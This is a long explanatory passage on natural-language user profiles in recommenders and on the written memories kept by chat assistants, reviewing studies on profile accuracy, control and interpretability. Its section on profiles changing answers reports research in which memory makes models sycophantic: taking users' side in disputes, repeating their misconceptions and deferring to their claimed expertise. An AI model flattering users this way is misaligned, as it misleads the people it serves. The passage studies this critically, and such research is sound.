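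Thirty-eight students marked the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. It probably was true of them, but it would have been just as true of their classmates. Forer's explanation is that people recognise such traits in themselves without realising how common they are in others. A film service could get the same response from Marta by telling her that she enjoys well-made dramas with believable characters.

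Forer also found that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements. Sixteen students gave the sketch full marks, but only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the sixteen doubted or rejected part of it. The students also approved of the questionnaire. Even the most critical student, who accepted five statements and gave the sketch 2, gave the questionnaire 4.

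People react to AI in much the same way. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people read invented predictions about their own behaviour and found those attributed to AI highly believable. People who believed the AI predictions more also tended to believe similar ones attributed to astrology. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that favourable predictions seemed more valid and more personal than unfavourable ones, so a flattering profile may get good ratings even if it is inaccurate.

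One safeguard is to have people rate their own profile mixed in with other people's, all unlabelled, and measure how much higher they rate their own. If Marta gives her own profile 6 out of 7 and a stranger's profile 5, most of her approval doesn't depend on the profile being about her.

### Twelve profiles of each listener and five of strangers

Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, used this safeguard at Deezer, a music streaming service. They recruited 64 of its staff, aged 22 to 48. For each of four periods (the previous 30, 90, 180 and 365 days), they took each person's most-played track by each of their 15 most-played artists. Using one track per artist stopped a favourite album from filling the list.

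Three language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then turned each list into a paragraph about the person's taste. The input included titles, artists, genres, release years, countries of origin and play counts, with an instruction not to dwell on the names of artists and tracks. With three models and four periods, each person had 12 profiles. These were mixed in random order with five profiles of other people, and participants rated how well each profile matched their own taste, from 1 to 7.

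The researchers scored each profile by taking a person's rating of it and subtracting the median rating that person gave the five strangers' profiles. If Marta rated the strangers' profiles 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the median would be 3, and a profile of her own that she rated 6 would score 3. This corrects for people who rate everything generously.

People rated their own profiles higher than strangers' profiles, so they were responding to more than generic flattery. The length of the listening history made no significant difference to the ratings, but the choice of model did. Llama's profiles scored highest, perhaps because they often named artists and tracks despite the instructions, which some participants said they liked. Names make it easy for people to pick out their own profile, even if the rest of the description is poor. The higher ratings therefore show that a profile is specific to someone,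 but not that it describes their taste well.

The paper includes three profiles of one listener, whose list was mostly electronic music and Latin pop. Gemini's profile, which scored 7, described both genres and mentioned that the person seemed to use some music for relaxation. DeepSeek's scored 4. It included rap and rock among the person's tastes, though the list had only one track labelled rap, by Bad Bunny, and one labelled rock, by the Latin pop duo Sin Bandera. Llama's also scored 4. It cited a track called "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" as a sign of interest in calming soundscapes, though the listener may have played it for a dog.

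### Listeners and genres that the models described less well

Specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, gave their profiles higher scores than generalists. Fifteen tracks can cover most of a metal fan's taste but only part of the taste of someone who also likes jazz, soul and rap. Older participants and people who listened to older songs also gave higher scores. Women gave slightly lower scores than men for DeepSeek and Gemini, with almost no difference for Llama. A preference for popular tracks made no clear difference.

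Profiles drawn from lists with more rap scored lower with all three models. This could be because the models describe rap badly, or because rap listeners differ in some other way, such as having broader tastes that are harder to summarise. The researchers therefore compared profiles with an above-median share of each genre against the rest, adjusting for the listener's age, long-term tastes and degree of specialisation. Profiles with more rap still scored lower for all three models, and those with more metal scored higher. Profiles with more Belgian or world music scored lower when Llama wrote them, but these genres made little difference for the other two models.

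Sguerra and colleagues could not tell whether the genre labels or the models were at fault. Poor labels can cause errors, as DeepSeek's profile of the Latin pop fan shows. But the models reacted differently to the same labels, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. The estimates for individual genres come from only 64 people, all employees of a music company, who can probably judge a phrase like "nu-disco" more easily than most listeners.

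Some participants' comments described problems that can't be identified from a rating. Several profiles contained invented track titles or credited tracks to the wrong artist. One person listened to a lot of reggae, but none of the profiles mentioned it. Another was unsure how to rate statements about artists' countries of origin because they didn't know where the artists came from. A third loved carioca funk and Afrobeat but rarely played them because they lacked good tracks. A recommender could help this person more than most, but a profile based on listening history would leave those genres out.

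### The best-liked profiles were not reliably the most useful

The researchers also tested whether the profiles that people rated highly led to better recommendations. They trained a model to convert profiles and track descriptions into vectors and rank tracks by how close their vectors were to the profile's. For each person, the model had to find ten tracks the person had played, mixed in with 1,000 they had not. The ten tracks were not among those used to generate the profiles.

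Higher-rated profiles from Gemini and Llama led to slightly better recommendations, but DeepSeek's showed no such link. People did not rate profiles higher when they covered a longer period, but those profiles tended to produce better recommendations, except for Llama's. Part of that advantage came from the test, because its ten tracks could come from any point in the year. People who liked popular tracks also got better recommendations, but they did not recognise themselves in their profiles any more than others did.

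Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a service could write one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender. Each profile could then suit its purpose, but Marta would be correcting a text the recommender does not use, unless the service also applied her corrections to the recommender's profile.

### A survey of video viewers

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of thousands of people in the United States who used a large video platform. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, grouped each person's recently watched videos by subject and had a language model write a short label for each group, such as the name of a Bengali television series. Each participant saw three videos from one randomly chosen group. Those who remembered watching them then saw the label and answered two questions about it.

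Over 80% of respondents said the label summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more videos on the topic. In a second survey, 57% preferred the generated descriptions to topics from a knowledge graph, an older kind of database of people, places and things. Another 20% thought the two were equally good, and the remaining 23% preferred the older topics or gave no preference.

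The participants behind the 80% figure answered an easier question than Deezer's staff did. They judged whether a label fitted three videos in front of them, which makes the Forer effect less of a worry, but the result is little evidence that the label fitted the person. If Marta's nephew had watched three cartoons on her account and she remembered them, she could truthfully say that "animated adventures" described them extremely well. The question about wanting more is a better measure of her own taste, but participants were not asked about topics drawn from strangers' histories, and many people might say yes to a popular topic they had never watched.

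The survey also couldn't reveal omissions, because someone who sees only one label can't tell whether the system has missed their other interests. When the researchers analysed why people were dissatisfied, they found that missing main interests were one of four common reasons. The others were interests inferred from occasional viewing, outdated interests and repetitive labels. Two of these problems also appeared in the reviews of Meta's CLEAR, where people rejected interests they no longer had or had never had.

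A live test compared the platform's ordinary recommendations with a version that also used generated interests. The generated interests raised watch time by 0.04% and active users by 0.03%, gains that were small but statistically significant on a platform with billions of users. The model also wrote new topics for each person to explore, and people were 13.6% more likely to watch a video suggested by one of these topics than one suggested by a summary of their existing interests. However, the platform showed the exploratory videos about 41% less often, so its ranking system may have selected only the most promising ones. Either way, people's agreement with the summaries does not show that the summaries were the most useful part of the profile.

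### Opposites, strangers and self-ratings

A result can look better or worse depending on which profile it is compared with. In Yun and colleagues' study of values, the 20 participants also rated answers that a model had written on their behalf, without knowing how it had produced each one. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 on a six-point "like me" scale, and answers based on their questionnaires averaged 4.62. Answers from a random persona averaged 3.70, and those from a persona with the opposite values averaged 2.27.

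The random persona scored slightly above the middle of the scale, so a rating of 3.7 means very little here. The chat-based answers beat the opposite persona by 2.56 points but the random one by only 1.13. People can easily reject an opposite persona, so a test that uses one can make a vague profile look accurate. Comparing against the profile of a real stranger of similar age and background is a harder test.

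Some profiles fail even the easy test of whether people can tell their own profile from its opposite. *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024) reports that 14 of 23 pupils of middle-school age picked their own. Guessing would give 11 or 12, so the difference could easily be chance.

Researchers can also run the comparison on a model, as Ryan and colleagues did when they checked personas against what other users had written about themselves. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) at Spotify had a language model rank five tracks, one of which the listener later played. The score is 1 if that track comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average was 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's, close to the 0.457 expected from random ordering. The profiles therefore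 contain information about particular listeners, and the model uses it even when it belongs to the wrong person. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make every statement in a profile correct, and no listener judged the profiles in this test.

Another safeguard is to ask people to describe themselves before they see the profile. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 employees of one organisation. The participants rated themselves on 92 statements about how they communicate at work. A language model had rated them on the same statements using 90 days of their meetings and messages. The two ratings matched exactly 24% of the time and differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale. The model rated people more favourably than they rated themselves, particularly on how precise they were, where its ratings averaged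 1.69 points higher.

The participants then saw both sets of ratings, with excerpts from their conversations as evidence. In 73 of 411 reviews (about 18%), they moved towards the model's rating, and in 142 they kept their own. The researchers think that many of the changes corrected mistakes in how people saw themselves, and one participant realised from the excerpts that they talked more than they had thought. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, especially a flattering one. If the researchers had asked for self-ratings only after showing the profile, they would have recorded these changes as agreement.

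In a blind comparison, participants ranked replies written from the model's profile of them first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for generic replies and 25% for replies written from their own ratings. The replies written from the model's profile also drew on excerpts from participants' real conversations, so the profile may not fully explain the preference. The comparison did not include replies written from a colleague's profile, so it could not show whether participants recognised their own style or just that of their workplace.

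A comparison with strangers would matter even more for value profiles, because almost anyone would agree that they value honesty and fairness. No participant in Sorensen and colleagues' study rated a value profile.

### Asking for films in plain language

People can also steer a recommender without a generated profile, by saying what they want. *CTRL-Rec* adds such requests to an ordinary recommender, which already scores films by what the person is likely to watch or enjoy:

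new score = ordinary score + w × match with the request

The number w sets how much the request counts. MovieLens, the public collection of ratings used here, has about 87,000 films, too many for a large language model to rate against every new request. The developers had the large model rate 220,000 examples in advance, from 1 to 5, for how well a film matches a request. Each score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, so a 10% chance of 3, 60% of 4 and 30% of 5 gives 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. They then trained two smaller models to reproduce these scores, one that turns a request into a vector and one that does the same for a film. The dot product of the two vectors estimates the match. The system computes the films' vectors beforehand, so it only has to compute one more vector for each new request.

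In one example, "Movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The training requests also included exclusions, such as horror films without zombies. This might help with negation, but the tests of CTRL-Rec did not measure exclusions separately. In Fazelnia and colleagues' tests, the embeddings failed to handle negation, and asking for no electronic music brought more of it.

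The developers combined a film's rank on each measure instead of its raw scores, and set w to 0.995 in the user study. If the two weights add up to 1, a film ranked one place lower on the request would have to rank 199 places higher on the person's history to make up for it. The history would then do little more than break ties, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system balances what people ask for with what they usually watch.

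Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system for eight minutes with a text box and eight minutes without one. They could filter by genre and decade in both versions. The first five rows of the table are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to control recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
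| Could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort needed | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Filters were valuable | 6.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |

The participants felt more in control, and their lists did change, since they contained fewer films the participants had already watched. But the participants did not mark significantly more films as interesting, and with 19 people the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss. The study found no sign of the harm that accompanied editing in YourNews, but it did not check whether the films matched what each person had asked for.

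The developers measured control separately, in a simulation. They picked two MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's top ten resemble the second's. They measured the gap as the distance between the average vectors of the two lists. Filters alone closed much of it. Adding written requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% when the lists started out similar, and by up to about 45% when they started out very different. In many cases, the two lists had no films in common.

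A language model wrote the requests in this test. It had access to the target list and revised its request up to three times from several starting points. The result shows how far a skilled writer's requests can move the recommendations. Marta has no list of ten films to compare with, and may know only that she wants something gentle.

Nobody measured both perceived and actual control in the same people. The participants also knew which version had the text box, so some of the extra control they reported may have come from having somewhere to type. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the text box but sometimes applying another participant's request, much as Deezer showed its staff strangers' profiles.

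## Written memories of the user in chat assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep written notes about their users. If Marta mentions a gluten allergy in March, she may not have to mention it again when she asks for recipes in June. These notes are natural-language profiles like those in the film recommenders, but because an assistant answers questions on any subject, it must also work out whether a note is relevant to the question.

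### What each assistant stores

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of separate facts, which the model saved mainly when users told it to. The list missed a lot and went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, describes a background process that draws on many past chats and keeps revising the memory. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

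Users see a summary of this memory. They can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or select "Don't mention this again". But according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources it does not display individually. Past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail can also shape an answer. A list of sources sometimes appears below the answer, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor.

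Claude's memory is a set of short text files, one for each topic, which Claude updates during a chat. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic promises that users can read, edit or delete every file and that a correction will apply to all later conversations. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* treats as a separate feature. An old chat can therefore affect an answer without appearing in the topic files, but the conversation shows the search and links to the chats Claude refers to.

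Google began releasing a Memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. It sorts stored information into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and users can edit it, delete entries and view a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account abroad. Gemini also uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights". A label below an answer usually shows when Gemini has used something the user asked it to save, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* acknowledges that the label is occasionally wrong.

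ChatGPT and Gemini therefore have hidden channels, as TEARS did with its history vector. Unlike that vector, much of the hidden material is ordinary text in the user's own chats, files and emails. Marta could read it if she knew where to look, but she would have to guess which of several hundred chats had affected an answer.

The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. By default, Claude does not store information about a person's health, religion or politics. If users allow it to, a notice appears each time it saves such information. Claude does not save some information, such as immigration status and criminal history, even if users ask it to. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if people share it.

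### Deleting one fact

If Marta has told all three assistants that she votes Green and now wants them to forget it, deleting the sentence from her profile is often not enough.

| Assistant | What Marta has to delete | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | The entry in the summary or saved memories, every chat and file that mentions it, and access to any connected app that contains it | "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less but leaves the original in place |
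| Claude | The topic file, or the part of it about her vote | Deleting only the chat leaves the memory, and deleting only the memory leaves a chat that Claude can search |
| Gemini | The entry in the summary, every chat that mentions it, and access to any connected app that contains it | Changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini's answers |

According to Google, a user who wants Gemini to stop using information from a connected app needs to both disconnect the app and delete the chats that repeat the information. Otherwise, Gemini might still use it from a past chat or find it in the app again. ChatGPT has a similar problem when someone wipes its memory and later turns the feature back on, because it may create new memories from the chats that remain.

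ChatGPT's older list was closer than the new summary is to Radlinski and colleagues' idea of storing confirmed facts apart from inferences, because a saved fact did not depend on the model's latest interpretation of the chats. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* says they used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change "really disruptive". This is only one complaint, but someone who has worded an instruction carefully has good reason to want it kept as written. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list.

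### When a model ignores a stated preference

An assistant can store a preference correctly and then fail to act on it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PrefEval, a set of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question to which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, someone says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans.

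Each preference came in three forms: the user stated it outright, revealed it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentioned it in passing during a chat about something else. The researchers inserted real conversations on other subjects, up to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), between the preference and the question. Another language model judged whether the answer respected the preference. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and disagreed with 5%.

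The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly. When users stated their preferences outright, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of unrelated conversation. The table shows results for three of the stronger models on one topic, restaurants for travellers. The reminder was a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference, added before the answer.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
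| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91%, so the model had evidently retained the preference but not applied it. After 300 turns, or roughly 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, probably because they could no longer retrieve the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, could still retrieve it but seldom used it without the reminder.

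These results support keeping a written memory, because a short note placed next to the question replaces both the reminder and the search. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar approach, retrieving the five most similar past exchanges and adding them to the prompt. On a multiple-choice version of the test, where guessing would score 25%, this raised the accuracy of the two models that could handle 84,000 tokens from 53% and 46% to 81% for both.

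Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on 80% of the topics, after which it followed preferences on the remaining topics better than it had with retrieval. Models followed a preference better when the conversation contained other preferences, even one that contradicted it. The researchers suspect that including several preferences increases a model's attention to all of them.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's 2025 and 2026 memory systems. Adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%. A typical adherence test checks whether someone who once said they were vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when they ask for help planning meals. The newer system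 still failed to follow users' preferences in more than a quarter of cases, though the scores can't be compared directly with PrefEval's because the questions differ.

### When a profile changes answers it should not affect

The stored preference matters to every question in PrefEval, so a model that worked people's preferences into every answer could get a perfect score. The reminders to consider a preference already caused some trouble of this kind, because models sometimes made one up.

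Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether a profile makes a model too agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an assistant, averaging 90 queries each. A language model then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile.

The researchers took ten everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong in all ten. Five models received a general version of each dispute, ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?", and answered in at most 75 words. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

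The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no information about the user, and how many percentage points the chats or the profile added.

| Model | No information | Full chats | Memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

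For the first three models, a summary of the chats did far more harm than the chats themselves. But the summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than anything the models learned about the user. Giving each model a stranger's profile with the same instruction would help separate the two effects. Even chats unrelated to the user made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can have a profile without becoming more sycophantic.

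The instruction to personalise resembles PrefEval's reminder. Telling a model to use information about a user makes it more likely to follow their preferences, such as a dislike of jazz, and may also make it more likely to take their side in an argument.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own political views on a four-point scale. Access to a student's chats made no significant difference overall. But when the model could infer the student's politics from the chats, its explanations were rated about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views. A profile that records how someone votes would give the model this information directly, so it could well have a similar effect, but the study did not test profiles on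 these questions.

Written memories can make a model's factual answers worse, as well as its advice. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and tested whether models would later repeat it instead of giving the correct answer. It compared models that read the earlier conversation with models that used one of three memory systems, which are programs that extract facts from chats and retrieve them later. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the extraction step, possibly because extraction removes a belief from its context. For example, if Marta says she thinks antibiotics cure colds and the assistant corrects her, the memory may keep her statement but leave out the correction.

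*PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with memories that contain false beliefs or very strong opinions. It finds that models may repeat the user's belief, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to the user's claimed expertise, even when nothing in the question pushes them to.

A belief that should not change a factual answer may still be useful for another question, so deleting every such memory would be an overreaction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant that has retrieved a memory can decide whether to follow it, update it, limit its influence or ignore it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance ratings served a similar purpose for value profiles.

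### "Prefers short answers, votes Green"

Suppose Marta's profile contains just this line, and she asks three questions:

- **What could I do to help my party before the local elections?** Both halves of the memory should matter. She wants a few suggestions, and they should be about the Greens.
- **Can you translate this letter from my landlord, leaving nothing out?** Neither half should matter. The translation has to be as long as the letter requires, and her vote is irrelevant.
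- **Which causes more deaths per unit of electricity, coal or nuclear power?** The answer can be short, but it should be coal however she votes. Many Green parties have campaigned against nuclear power, so a sycophantic model might hedge or say nuclear.

A developer could ask each question 20 times with four versions of the memory. These results are invented:

| Memory | Party question: average words | Party question: answers about the Greens | Letter: average words | Power question: answers naming coal |
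| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 240 | 0 of 20 | 600 | 20 of 20 |
| Prefers short answers | 90 | 0 of 20 | 420 | 20 of 20 |
| Votes Green | 240 | 20 of 20 | 600 | 15 of 20 |
| Both | 90 | 20 of 20 | 420 | 15 of 20 |

On the party question, the assistant uses the memory perfectly and would get full marks on a test like PrefEval. But the preference for short answers has also led the assistant to leave out 30% of the letter from Marta's landlord, and the memory of her vote has made a quarter of its answers about power stations wrong. She would struggle to notice either fault, since she sees only one version of each answer and can't read the original letter.

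The same grid tests edit locality, as in the recommender experiments. If Marta deletes "votes Green", only the advice about her party should change. Here the deletion would also correct the answers about coal, although she would have had no reason to connect them with that line.

Claude would save the second half of this memory only if Marta had chosen to include sensitive topics. Leaving it out removes one way for her vote to affect the answer about coal, but Claude would then have to ask which party she meant or search her old chats. She could also keep the memory and narrow it, for example to "prefers short answers, except for translations". ChatGPT's summary accepts instructions about when to bring up a subject. Text has an advantage over a vector here because users can state exceptions, provided the model follows them.

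### How many people check

The three companies' help pages and announcements explain in detail how to edit a memory, but give no figures on how many people open, correct or delete one. The chatbot in Jain and colleagues' study let participants delete any exchange they wanted to keep out of the research, and only six did, removing 14 queries in total. They were protecting their privacy rather than correcting a profile, so this is weak evidence of how often people would fix a mistake.

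Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts, and Google announced the same default for Gemini's use of past chats in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Judging by the Tutor field trial, most people will leave their memories alone, so many probably have a profile that they have never read.

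## Attempts to make learned embeddings readable

Services that use written profiles usually lose some accuracy in exchange for readability. The strongest argument for embeddings is that a service could keep the accurate vector and work out what it contains. If a service could rewrite Marta's vector as a list of named tastes, she could read and edit the list without the service having to fit her whole history into a paragraph.

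### Splitting a vector into features

Kozaczuk and colleagues, a team at Amazon, assume that a person's behaviour comes from a few habits, such as owning a dog or looking after a new baby. They call these behavioural modes. If a system builds an embedding by averaging the vectors of everything a person has bought, the result is roughly a weighted sum with one direction for each mode:

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

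u is the person's vector, each d is the average vector for one mode, and each w is that mode's share of the person's activity. The sum is only approximate for neural networks that process the order of someone's choices.

A vector with two coordinates can have only two directions at right angles, so if there are three modes, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it is one reason single coordinates mean so little. Related modes, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", overlap even when the vector has more than enough coordinates to keep them at right angles.

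Marta's vector was (0.8, −0.3). Suppose that the service's embeddings contain three directions: (0.8, −0.6) for family dramas, (0.6, 0.8) for dry comedies and (0, 1) for war films. Her vector is then

0.82 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0.24 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.3)

which describes someone who likes family dramas and, to a lesser extent, dry comedies. But 1 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0.3 × (0, 1) gives exactly the same vector, and describes someone who likes family dramas and war films. To choose between such descriptions, Kozaczuk and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that prefers low totals. It would pick the correct description here because 0.82 + 0.24 = 1.06 is less than 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A lower total does not guarantee a true description, though.

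The autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the weights. Its encoder computes a weight for each feature, called an activation, and sets any negative value to zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction and adds up the results to get û, a reconstruction of the original vector. Training on many users' vectors minimises

‖u − û‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

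where λ controls how strongly the system favours low totals. Most activations end up at zero. Rotating all the embeddings would no longer make a label meaningless, because the feature's direction can rotate with them.

In a test on 6,040 MovieLens users, the autoencoder rewrote 256-coordinate vectors using 1,024 features, about 80 of which were active for each person. For 5,027 American online shoppers, it used 512 features, with about 23 active per person. Checking all of one person's active features in the film system would therefore mean reading about 80 labels.

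### Naming the features and searching by name

Kozaczuk and colleagues named each feature by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples of ten people with high activations and ten for whom the feature was inactive. The model wrote a name, a short description and a confidence score, and the researchers ignored features that scored below 0.6. For films, the examples were summaries of each person's viewing history that the same model had written, so the feature labels came from natural-language profiles.

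The researchers then used the labels to find groups of people. For a request such as "fans of Alfred Hitchcock films", a language model picked the relevant features, and the system ranked people by how strongly those features activated for them. The table shows lift, which is the number of matching people at the top of the list divided by the number expected from random selection. The film results are for one of the two recommenders tested.

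| People to find | Labelled features | Text baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoppers who later bought from a category, such as gardening | 1.93 | 1.39 |
| Shoppers who had a baby or moved house | 5.30 | 2.13 |
| Fans of a type of film or director | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Film viewers of a certain age, gender or occupation | 2.00 | 1.28 |

Labelled features found more of the right people than the text baseline in every test, although the baseline ranked the full list of film fans about as well. The baseline used a small language model to embed film titles or product categories, averaged the embeddings, and compared the average with the request. The results show that labels can make a vector searchable. Because the baseline didn't use written profiles, they don't show that labelled vectors are better than the paragraphs a system like TEARS writes.

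The activations explained 92.5% of the variation in the shoppers' vectors and about 96% in the film viewers'. These figures include features without a reliable label. About 35% of the active film features failed the confidence test, compared with 7% of the shopping features. Reliably labelled features therefore probably explain well below 96% of the variation in the film viewers' vectors, though Kozaczuk and colleagues do not report the figure.

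Real data cannot show whether the activations are right for each person, so the researchers also generated purchases for 100,000 artificial shoppers with known mixtures of 75 modes. Using embeddings from a trained recommender, the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75. It was less accurate about how much of each mode a shopper had, so even if "dog lover" is a real pattern in the data, the system may be wrong about how well it fits Marta. On a scale where 1 means exactly the right proportions, the autoencoder scored 0.58, while the best possible linear method scored 0.78.

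### A user as weights on shared rewards

Personalised reward models offer a shorter vector to read. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), all users share a small set of reward functions, each of which gives an answer a score. A user is a list of weights on those functions, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1:

reward for user i = wᵢ · R(question, answer)

The system applies matrix factorisation to chatbot answers. It learns the shared functions R and the weights together, then keeps R fixed for a new user and learns only that user's weights. Variational preference learning instead needs a separate encoder to infer its vector.

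Suppose one function gives higher scores to brief answers and another to detailed ones. A brief answer scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and a long answer scores 0 and 3. If Marta's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her rewards are 1.6 for the brief answer and 0.6 for the long one, which gives a 73% chance that she prefers the brief one. She could easily understand "80% brevity, 20% detail", but LoRe's functions have no labels.

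Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of real people's choices in PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a model without personalisation. These figures are unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* identifies a bug in the released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by their formatting. When the researchers who found the bug fixed it, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than a reward model without personalisation. LoRe's developers told them that the bug had affected the published numbers. The researchers did not rerun LoRe's test on 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, where Bose and colleagues had reported 66.5% against 63.7%.

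Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

It also allows negative weights, so one person can reward what another penalises. On Community Alignment, where the 200 people studied made a median of 225 comparisons, RBD predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model and 61% for the corrected LoRe. Removing the personal deviations by setting every δᵤ to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

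The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. With artificial users whose tastes the researchers had chosen, a user's own direction predicted choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's. When they planted two opposite preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM may still contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent in some other way, but if Marta opened her δᵤ in a model like this one, she would mostly be reading noise. Written summaries hadn't added much on PRISM either, so the data may be more of a problem than the use of vectors.

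The shared direction improved predictions, so the researchers tried to interpret it. They had Claude write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or fluency, and used the average difference between the two answers' embeddings as that quality's direction. The shared direction matched seven of the 11 qualities better than chance, but only weakly. The strongest match was confidence, with a cosine similarity of 0.08, so confidence accounts for about 0.6% of the shared direction's squared length.

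### Experts for different kinds of question

Another approach is to train a reward model so that its parts are easier to interpret. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of experts in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. Each expert is a small scoring function that scores an answer, and a router weights each score according to the question.

Ordinary training produces experts that behave almost identically and a router that uses them almost equally. Wang and colleagues therefore added three terms to the training objective. One favours using few experts for each question, one keeps all the experts in use across the dataset, and one penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together.

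They tested the method on Reddit questions from four areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model never received these categories, but 85% of the questions that most strongly activated each of its five experts came from a single area, compared with 61% for an ordinary mixture. On a larger set of preferences, a language model wrote descriptions of 20 experts based on the questions for which the router gave each one the most weight. The expert described as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" scored 32 points higher than the average expert on such questions.

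The table shows what this cost in accuracy.

| Reward model | Reddit answers | Larger preference set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scoring function | 70.7% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 70.2% | 83.8% |

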